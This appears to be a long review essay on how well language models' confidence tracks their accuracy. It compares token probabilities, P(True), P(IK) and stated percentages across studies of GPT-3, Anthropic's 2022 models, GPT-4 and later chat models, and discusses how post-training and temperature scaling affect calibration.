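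Most studies have not found that a model predicts its own correctness better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly on MMLU (*Generalized Correctness Models*). Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for an unrelated model, Qwen2.5 72B, on the same task. When the researchers also showed the models the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. Lin and colleagues also showed GPT-3 the answers, so part of GPT-3's success could have come from checking the arithmetic, which another capable model could do too.

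Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a possible flaw in such comparisons. Pairs of models in their study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On those questions, a probe of another model can do well by predicting that model's own success. They therefore trained probes on all the questions but compared them only where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe of the model's own internal states had a small advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In mathematics, it had no advantage, and on the full test sets even a probe of an embedding model did as well.

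This weakens the argument from GPT-3's embeddings, because it shows that an embedding can help predict mathematical errors without containing anything private to the model that made them. The two studies differ, however, because Ashuach and colleagues gave their probes only the question and used harder mathematical problems. Nobody has shown that GPT-3 lacked private information about its arithmetic, but Lin and colleagues' evidence can be explained without such information.

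### Accuracy and consistency as separate signals

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, a set of medical exams, and a program that generated arithmetic problems. Counting versions with four and ten options separately, there were five question sets.

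For each question, the researchers defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the right option. They then calculated output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H/log(M)

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. The formula does not depend on which option is right. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

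Yax and colleagues adjusted each model and added a linear probe that turned its final internal state into a confidence. They trained both to minimize the squared difference between this confidence and accuracy. They kept whole topics out of training, including history and philosophy from MMLU-Pro and ophthalmology from the medical set. On these topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73. Before training, the correlation was 0.04 when the models wrote their confidence as a percentage. Part of the improvement may come from replacing written percentages with a probe.

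The average of 0.73 combines subjects with different results. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was much too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

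The researchers then tested every trained model on all five question sets. The table gives confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over models. A positive figure means confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
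| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medical | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medical | All five sets | −0.13 |

The confidence of models trained on other subjects also followed consistency on arithmetic, so arithmetic itself does not explain the positive figure. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training questions included multiplication by two-digit and three-digit numbers. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved from accuracy towards consistency as questions became less similar to the training data.

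On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, confidence followed consistency early in training. Later, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on new topics. Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because it is a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy near the training data to third-person knowledge, which an observer might gain by watching which questions a model gets wrong.

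### What this means for GPT-3

The distinction between reporting consistency and reporting typical accuracy separates honesty from calibration more clearly than Lin and colleagues' tests do. If GPT-3 had learned to report how consistent its answers were, it would have been expressing something about its own state, even where that made it overconfident. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) similarly judge the faithfulness of a model's wording by how much its own answers vary. If GPT-3 had instead learned how often it was right on each kind of question, it could have been well calibrated while repeating what an observer would know.

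The Multi-answer results suggest that consistency does not fully explain GPT-3's stated confidence. When a question has many right answers, GPT-3 may give a different one each time, so its consistency may be low even though it is likely to be right. Its token probabilities were far too low on these questions for the same reason. From the calibration errors and the average accuracy of about 58%, one can estimate that token probabilities averaged roughly 24% and stated numbers roughly 42%. GPT-3 had apparently learned something about how easy the questions were that the spread of its answers would not show, though this could be a judgement about the questions rather than private knowledge.

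Arithmetic is also where Yax and colleagues found the clearest sign of learned accuracy. Lin and colleagues kept all multiplication out of training, which made their test more demanding than Yax and colleagues' arithmetic test. But it was still much closer to the training data than a medical exam would be, so good calibration on that test is weak evidence that GPT-3 would have been calibrated on history or biology. The comparison between the two studies is only suggestive, because Yax and colleagues used a probe, asked for confidence before the answer, and studied small models that answered without reasoning.

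Like answer frequency, consistency is high when a model keeps making the same mistake. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may hold false beliefs as firmly as true ones, so the model itself may be unable to detect some of its errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's usual answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Other errors became much rarer as Qwen and Llama models increased in size, but self-consistent errors did not.

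A method based on the variety of sampled answers had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent. With self-consistent errors, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse. Probes of a model's internal states did better. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, their AUROC was 0.92 with inconsistent errors and 0.79 with self-consistent ones. Since the probes could detect some confident mistakes, Yax and colleagues' suggestion that such mistakes may be undetectable from the inside is too pessimistic for at least some of them.

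Adding a probe of a second model raised the figure from 0.79 to 0.87. Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

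## Confidence read from token probabilities in Anthropic's 2022 study and GPT-4

Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can read a confidence level from them without asking the model to state one. In July 2022, two months after Lin and colleagues released their GPT-3 study, Anthropic published a detailed test of this approach, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The test covered four Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training.

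### Choosing between lettered options

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions. Each prompt gave a question, listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ended with "Answer:". They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters, which avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways.

In this format the largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on the exam questions of MMLU. It was also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that language models find difficult, so good calibration did not depend on high accuracy. Larger models had lower calibration error in almost all cases, and the error fell further when the prompt included five worked examples.

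Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. It was worse in the usual BIG Bench format, where a model has to copy out its chosen option in full. It was also much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. A model can answer a question with concrete options just by comparing them, but to use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether each option is correct on its own. A user needs the same judgment about a single answer.

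### P(True): judging a proposed answer

P(True) directly tests a model's judgement of whether an answer is correct. Suppose the model is asked for the third president of the United States and answers "James Monroe". A new prompt repeats the question, gives Monroe as the proposed answer, and asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). The proposed answer can be a word or a computer program, because the judgement is always a single letter.

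Kadavath and colleagues used this method on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school mathematics problems and Python functions. With a fixed prompt containing six mixed examples, the largest model tended to give right answers a higher P(True) than wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated. Many were near 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer, right or wrong, got more than 50%.

Calibration became reasonably good when the prompt contained 20 examples from the same task. The examples improved AUROC much less, so they did little to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. They may mainly have shown the model how often answers to that kind of question are right.

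Models judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models. A model rarely generates an answer that it would rate as clearly wrong, so it tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

Showing the model several of its own answers before it judged one of them clearly improved performance on questions with short answers. The gain was smaller for programs and worked mathematics solutions. In the researchers' example, the prompt lists five attempts at the question about the third president (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington), and the model then judges Monroe. The list shows how often each answer appeared, 20% for Monroe and 40% for Jefferson, and the model can weigh these frequencies against its other knowledge.

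The prompts for the pretrained models in this study did not explicitly mark who had written a proposed answer, whereas chat prompts mark which text came from the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A chat model's P(True) can therefore depend on whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the model's.

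### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction that the model will answer a question correctly, made before it has proposed anything. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model that produces this one number, then trained the whole model to predict its own success:

1. They drew 30 answers to each training question, with some randomness.
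2. They marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They made one training example per answer, labelled "I know" if it was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong.

If 20 of the 30 answers are right, the training loss is lowest when P(IK) is about 67%. This method gives each question its own target, whereas Lin and colleagues gave every question in a sub-task the same label.

The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten. They hoped that worked examples in the prompt would help it on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the extra output instead. They still thought the written version was worth revisiting.

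Anthropic trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone. It trained another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, missing words (LAMBADA) and Python functions, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | AUROC: TriviaQA training | AUROC: four-task training | Brier: TriviaQA training | Brier: four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
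| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers are right. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often far too low on other tasks. On LAMBADA, it was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. On arithmetic, P(IK) ranked questions very well but its overall level was wrong, which is why four-task training could cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042 with only a small rise in AUROC. On GSM8K, four-task training changed P(IK) from underconfident to overconfident.

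P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The P(IK) training had not included questions preceded by such articles.

To check whether P(IK) reflected a model's own knowledge or only the difficulty of the question, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success. B was better than A at predicting B's success, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two were equally good at predicting A's. This is some evidence that a model has privileged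 access to what it knows, but the effect is small.

### Comparison with GPT-3's written confidence

| | P(True) | P(IK) | GPT-3's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One proposed answer | A question, before any answer | One answer already given |
| Training | None | The whole model, with an added output | GPT-3, to write a percentage or code word |
| Labels | A few marked answers in the prompt, for good calibration | 30 marked answers per training question | Accuracy on 100 questions per sub-task |
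| What the user must see | Token probabilities | The added output | Only the text |

P(True) is the easiest method to set up with access to token probabilities, and the indirect logit is a trained version of it. P(True) can be used to judge any proposed answer, including one from a person or another model. Software can use P(IK) to decide whether to look something up before the model starts answering, but P(IK) cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. P(IK) can also be high when the model is merely likely to guess right. Owain Evans, a co-author of the GPT-3 study, gave the Anthropic researchers the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where a model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time.

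GPT-3's stated confidence needed the most specific training, but a company can offer it to users without releasing token probabilities.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Two calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became a standard reference for the effect of post-training. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a subset of the MMLU questions and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters A, B, C and D. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training with reinforcement learning.

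The plots show token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI did not ask GPT-4 to state a percentage, so the plots do not show how well calibrated such statements would have been. The bins include the probabilities of all four options, not just the one GPT-4 preferred. Kadavath and colleagues note that ECE is higher under the usual practice of counting only the preferred option, so the 0.007 is not directly comparable with figures from other studies.

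### Why rewards concentrate probability

Pretraining favours accurate probabilities, because its loss is a proper scoring rule. Training for reward gives no such incentive. If a model gives answer A the probability p and answer B the rest, its expected reward is

p × reward(A) + (1 − p) × reward(B)

If A's reward is even slightly higher, this keeps rising until p reaches 100%. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result distribution collapse. In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. They show that the best possible outcome is then

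new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that, on each of a group of questions, a pretrained model gives 60% probability to its top answer and 40% to one alternative, and the top answer is right 60% of the time. If the top answer always earns one more point of reward than the alternative, its probability rises to 92% with β at 0.5 and to 99.6% with β at 0.2, but it is still right only 60% of the time. A reward that reliably went to the right answer would raise accuracy along with confidence. Calibration worsens when an answer earns more reward for some other reason, such as sounding plausible.

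People who rate replies for RLHF mostly compare whole replies, not letters, so it is less obvious why RLHF should change the letters' probabilities. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on people's preferences tend to exaggerate them, and that this leads the models to favour one letter too strongly as well. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, for example, the model tends to favour it by more than 70 to 30. Further training on question sets lowered the ECE of such models from 14–20% to 2–7%.

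Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B to compare the effects of different stages of post-training. The pretrained version and one trained only to imitate example replies were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They measured confidence by how often the model gave an answer, so the worse calibration after DPO is not limited to the probabilities of multiple-choice letters.

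### Adjusting the temperature

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after RLHF. Their token probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a simple correction largely fixed this. The correction divides the logarithm of each probability by a temperature T, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For example, if two options have probabilities of 95% and 5%, a T of 2.5 lowers the 95% to about 76%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

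The same temperature of 2.5 worked on three sets of questions, which would make sense if RLHF had made the model's original probabilities more extreme by a similar factor everywhere. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might instead make some answers more likely and others less likely regardless of their original probabilities, which no single temperature could correct.

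Newer models show the same problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. Post-training raised ECE in all five pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262, partly because accuracy fell by about 10 points.

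They attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but their test suggests the chat format matters at least as much. The post-trained models made many more errors at 95% confidence or above than the originals. When three of them received the original models' plain prompts, about 50% to 85% of those extra errors disappeared.

Mathematics adds a further difficulty, because the model's written reasoning has largely settled the final answer before the model states it. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five post-trained models on three sets of word problems. One of them, Qwen3 4B, was wrong on 6.2% of GSM8K problems and 29.9% of those in GSMHard, a version with larger numbers. The ECE of its answers' token probabilities was 0.062 on GSM8K and 0.298 on GSMHard. These figures nearly equal the error rates, as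 happens when almost every answer gets a probability close to 100%. P(True) did hardly better, with ECEs of 0.062 and 0.285.

Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE for every model on every set. But some of that improvement may have come from average confidence happening to be close to accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.053 on GSM8K but 0.457 on GSMHard. These figures imply an average confidence of roughly 80% on both sets, while accuracy dropped from 82% to 35%.

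Ma and colleagues also fitted a temperature for each model and question set. The best values ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, so the 2.5 that suited Anthropic's early models does not work in every case. A temperature fitted on one question set also did not always work on another, even for the same model. Applying Llama's GSMHard temperature to GSM8K raised the ECE from 0.166 to about 0.38, because it lowered the model's confidence on problems it usually got right.

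## Stated percentages against answer probabilities in five chat models

In 2023, many of the companies behind popular chat models did not release token probabilities. Tian and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford tested whether people could get well-calibrated confidence from these models by asking for it. They only changed the prompts, whereas Lin and colleagues had trained GPT-3 on thousands of labelled examples to produce calibrated percentages.

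The five models were ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of June 2023), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta. All five had been post-trained on human feedback. They answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who ran the GPT-3 study, had written TruthfulQA to test whether models repeat common misconceptions.

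The models answered in their own words, so a correct answer could be worded differently from the reference answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 compare each TriviaQA answer with the reference, and GPT-3.5 do the same for the other two sets.

### Different ways of asking

With the basic prompt, the model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0, in a single reply. In the two-stage version, the model first gives only its answer, then gives the probability in response to a second message.

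Other prompts ask for two or four guesses, each with a probability. A model asked for the capital of Australia might reply with Canberra at 70%, Sydney at 20%, Melbourne at 5% and Perth at 1%. The researchers took the guess with the highest probability as the answer, so this reply would count as Canberra with 70% confidence. They borrowed the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where experiments had found that people become less overconfident if they first consider alternatives. Another group of prompts asks the model to reason step by step before giving its answer or probability.

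In the last group, the model picks a likelihood phrase instead of giving a number. The phrases come from a fixed list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers converted the model's choice into a number in two ways. The first used the University of Illinois survey, in which 123 people, mostly undergraduates who knew the survey's author through social media, gave a percentage for each of 17 phrases. The median was 95% for "almost certain", 90% for "highly likely", 70% for "likely" and 2% for "almost no chance".

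The second way bases each phrase's percentage on how often the model was right when it used the phrase, not on what people think the phrase means. The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions and measured this accuracy on the rest. If the model's "almost certain" answers were right 80% of the time, the phrase counted as 80% on the questions set aside. They repeated this until each fifth of the questions had been set aside once.

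For comparison, they measured answer frequency over ten samples per question.

### Calibration error with one guess and with four

The table gives the ECE (lower is better) for answer frequency and for percentages stated in a single reply.

| Model | SciQ: frequency | SciQ: one guess | SciQ: four guesses | TruthfulQA: frequency | TruthfulQA: one guess | TruthfulQA: four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
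| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

When the models gave four guesses, their stated confidence had a lower ECE than answer frequency for all five models on the two question sets other than TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, it was lower for four models and nearly equal for Claude 1 (0.075 for stated confidence and 0.074 for answer frequency). Across all fifteen pairings of model and question set, the average ECE was 0.134 for stated confidence with four guesses and 0.254 for answer frequency.

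Stating a percentage for a single guess improved calibration much less, and less reliably. On SciQ, Claude 1's ECE rose from 0.216 with answer frequency to 0.265 with a stated percentage, and Claude 2's rose from 0.181 to 0.204. Claude 1 also did slightly worse on TruthfulQA. The stated percentage beat answer frequency in the other twelve pairings of model and dataset, but GPT-4's ECE on SciQ improved by less than 0.02.

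The two-stage prompt worsened calibration when it asked for only one guess. ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ was 0.340, compared with 0.234 when it gave its answer and probability together. Reasoning before the answer helped little. With reasoning and two stages, ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ was 0.323, still worse than the 0.256 from answer frequency. This was slightly better than the two-stage prompt without reasoning, as it was on all three sets, so the second stage may have worsened calibration more than the reasoning did. But the researchers tried two more reasoning prompts on ChatGPT, one of them in a single stage, and found no consistent improvement. All the questions test factual recall, which requires little reasoning.

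It is not clear why asking for four guesses helps so much. The model may weigh the alternatives, as people do in the psychology experiments. Or it may have to leave some probability for the other three answers, which lowers the first figure whether or not the question is hard. Tian and colleagues also reported ECE after fitting a temperature to each set of confidences, and these results support the second explanation. On SciQ, averaged over the five models, temperature scaling cut the error for one guess from 0.220 to 0.076, and for four guesses from 0.085 to 0.052. One guess with a single correction to the general level of confidence thus gave most of the benefit of asking for four.

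The same correction lowered the figure for answer frequency much less, from 0.228 to 0.172. One reason may be that scaling doesn't change a confidence of exactly 100%, which an answer gets whenever all ten samples agree.

### Numbers for likelihood phrases

Phrases worked about as well as percentages from the one-guess prompt. With the survey's values, GPT-4's ECE was 0.148 on SciQ and 0.241 on TruthfulQA, both lower than with a single stated percentage. Llama 2 did worse with phrases on TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.179, compared with 0.071 for percentages.

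Replacing the survey's values with measured accuracy lowered GPT-4's ECE to 0.028 on SciQ and 0.082 on TruthfulQA, and lowered Llama 2's on TruthfulQA from 0.376 to 0.047. These are among the lowest errors in the study, but fitting the values requires several hundred marked answers from the same question set. A reader who sees "almost certain" doesn't know that answers with that phrase have been correct 60% of the time on similar questions, so the survey's values come closer to measuring how much the words would mislead someone.

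Fitting also did not improve ranking. On SciQ, GPT-4 scored 0.835 on the study's ranking measure with the survey's values and 0.828 with the fitted ones. The model chose the same phrases in both cases, and changing a phrase's value can't separate two answers that share that phrase.

The choice of phrases shows that the models could partly distinguish the questions they were more likely to get wrong. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, and the drop was marked for GPT-4, but neither model lowered its confidence far enough.

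### Ranking hardly improved

The study's ranking measure, which the researchers call AUC, is the average of the accuracies for the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20%, and so on up to the whole set. It is different from the AUROC used elsewhere. A system whose confidence is uninformative gets a score equal to its overall accuracy. Of the example systems that each got six of ten answers right, System B, which always stated 60%, would score 0.60, and System C, which used two levels of confidence, would score about 0.73.

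Averaging the published scores over the five models gives the following.

| Question set | ECE: frequency | ECE: four guesses | AUC: frequency | AUC: four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.106 | 0.062 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| SciQ | 0.228 | 0.085 | 0.765 | 0.721 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.428 | 0.256 | 0.405 | 0.478 |

On SciQ, ECE fell by more than half while AUC got slightly worse. Over all three sets, the average AUC was almost the same, at 0.689 for answer frequency and 0.691 for four guesses. Asking for percentages would therefore not, on average, have helped someone find the least certain tenth of the answers to check.

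TruthfulQA is the exception. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.462 with sampling to 0.619 with stated percentages, and Claude 2's rose from 0.319 to 0.473. This fits the purpose of the questions, which is to test for common misconceptions. A model tends to repeat a misconception in all ten samples, which puts the answer's estimated probability at 100%, but the percentage it states can still be lower.

AUC also depends on accuracy, and the two methods can return different answers to the same question. The most common of ten answers may well be right more often than a single guess, which would raise the AUC of answer frequency without making it a better measure of confidence. Claude 1's AUC on SciQ fell from 0.786 to 0.667, and the published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from worse answers.

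### Ten samples in place of token probabilities

Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is typically better calibrated than "the model's conditional probabilities". They could not read those probabilities from the closed models, so they instead compared stated confidence with how often the model gave each answer in ten samples, and they did the same for Llama 2. Doubling the number of samples for ChatGPT did not meaningfully improve the calibration of these frequencies, so the small sample is probably not the main problem.

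The sampling settings matter more for Claude. The researchers used each closed model's default, which for Claude was a "top-p" of 0.7. At each step, the model samples from just enough of the most probable tokens to reach 70% of the probability. If a one-token answer has a probability of 75%, Claude will therefore give it 100% of the time. Answer frequency can thus exaggerate Claude's token probabilities, however well calibrated they are.

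*Express Your Doubts* (2025) raises a more basic objection to treating either frequency or token probability as a model's confidence. A model that rightly gives an answer a 60% chance has no reason to produce it only 60% of the time. If the only alternative has a 40% chance, always giving the first answer yields 60% accuracy, while giving each answer in proportion to its chance yields 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. On this view, a model trained to answer well should look overconfident when its confidence is measured by counting its answers, and its stated percentage is a more natural measure of its uncertainty. This is a good reason to expect the result that Tian's group found, but it does not show that the stated percentages contain much information about individual questions. Judging by the AUC figures, they often contained no more than the frequencies did.

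### How the choice of token probability changes the verdict

Open models allow a more direct comparison. Kim and Kang collected answers with the one-guess prompt from the 2023 study, then recomputed each answer's token probability with different text before it. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. Each answer's stated confidence and grade stayed the same, so any change in the result of the comparison had to come from how they measured the token probability.

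The text before the answer made the largest difference. The next table shows averages over the 20 pairings of model and question set. Stated confidence is the same in every row, so its AUROC is always 0.702.

| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
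| The full prompt, including the request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence appears to rank answers far better than token probability does when the bare question is used, but the result reverses with the full prompt that produced the answers. The average gap between the two methods' AUROCs was 0.145 with the bare question, and changing to the full prompt moved it by 0.189. The same change moved the gap in ECE by 0.287, compared with an average gap of 0.304. Three larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, and a larger Ministral model showed shifts at least as big.

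Most of the difference came from the instruction to answer briefly, perhaps because a model that sees only a question is likely to start a full sentence, and the probability of a one-word answer such as "Canberra" then depends on style as much as on knowledge. The request for a probability was not responsible, since deleting it from the full prompt left the AUROC of token probability at 0.759.

The middle row is the closest match to the 2023 study, which sampled its ten answers with nearly the same instruction. In that row, token probability ranked the answers slightly better than stated confidence did. The comparison is loose because the models are smaller and a token probability is not a frequency, but it does not support the idea that asking a model for its confidence is the better way to rank answers.

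A second choice is which string to score. If a model answers "Sydney", for example, a researcher could score the reference answer, "Canberra", instead. With the full prompt, this substitution lowered the average token probability from 0.732 to 0.273 and moved the ECE gap by 0.224. With the bare question, it moved the gap by only 0.054. The substitution also raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.757 to 0.783, because models give the reference answer a much higher probability when they have answered correctly. It can't be used to measure confidence in practice, since it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

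Other choices had smaller or more uneven effects. Combining the token probabilities differently changed the ECE gap by about 0.06. Marking answers by exact match instead of a looser rule changed it by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the full prompt. Exact match lowers measured accuracy. With the bare question, token probabilities were mostly too low and stated percentages too high, so lower accuracy reduced the ECE of the token probabilities and raised that of the stated percentages. With the full prompt, both were too high, so ECE rose for both.

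The problem largely disappears when the model picks a lettered option. In that format, changing the prompt moved the ECE gap by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and it never changed which method ranked answers better. Multiple-choice comparisons are therefore easier to trust, but they test something users seldom ask for.

Kim and Kang also tested what affects the stated percentages. The models stated 91% confidence on average in their own right answers and 81% in their own wrong ones. When the researchers inserted an answer for the model to rate, it stated only 5.6 points more confidence in a right answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. Wording had a larger effect. On TriviaQA, the models stated 11.4 points more confidence in the standard form of a right answer than in an alternative name for the same thing.

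### Hedging, percentages and token probabilities in 80 models

The widest comparison so far, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (May 2025), tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One prompt asked each model to explain its reasoning, hedge its wording if it was unsure, choose a letter and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers took three measures of confidence from each reply: the stated number, the token probability, and another model's judgment of how certain the wording sounded with the number removed. The judging model was Llama 4 Maverick.

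On average, this judged wording outperformed both stated numbers and token probabilities, beating the second-best method by roughly 10% in both ECE and AUROC. Results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: token | ECE: wording | AUROC: number | AUROC: token | AUROC: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
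| Grok 3 beta | 77% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26% | 0.677 | 0.606 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |

For GPT-4.1, token probability had less than half the calibration error of the other two measures, while for Grok 3 it had the most. Wording has a large lead only for the weak models at the bottom, and that lead is suspicious. Qwen3 0.6B answers a quarter of the questions correctly and its stated numbers are close to useless, yet its hedging supposedly separates right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-4.1's does. The judge, a strong model that gets 79% on MMLU-Pro, was given the question and the explanation. It may have marked down replies whose reasoning looked wrong, even though its instructions were to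 judge only how certain they sounded. The researchers checked the judge on unverifiable sentences, such as a claim that someone's boss owns a blue car. That check shows that the judge understands hedging words, but not whether errors in an explanation also influence its score.

The study also dropped 17% of replies on average because they didn't follow the required format, and most of its models were so small that few people would choose them first. I would not take its ranking as evidence that models hedge better than they state percentages.

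A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), avoided part of this problem. The team thought the 123-person survey covered too few phrases to represent ordinary hedging, so they collected human ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small model to reproduce them. The model's predictions were typically about 7 points from the human ratings, compared with 14 points for GPT-5 when the team simply asked it for a rating.

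With this scoring, hedging no longer ranked answers better than stated numbers did. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini's hedging had an AUROC of 0.665 when the prompt asked it to hedge, against 0.791 for its stated numbers. Hedging still had the lower ECE, at 0.231 against 0.327. It did worse on both measures without that instruction, so a user who asks an ordinary question gets the least reliable hedging.

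### When asking beats reading probabilities

Asking a model for a percentage has a clear advantage when the user can see only its text and wants a roughly accurate confidence level for a short factual answer. The best-supported prompt asks for several guesses with probabilities in one reply. It needs only one response, while measuring answer frequency takes ten, and it roughly halved the calibration error in the 2023 study. It is also worth trying on questions with a common wrong answer.

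The case for using stated confidence is weaker for someone who has token probabilities and some marked answers to similar questions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that token probabilities were generally a better guide to what a model knew than its stated confidence. They needed marked questions from the same field to set the probability above which a model counted as knowing the answer.

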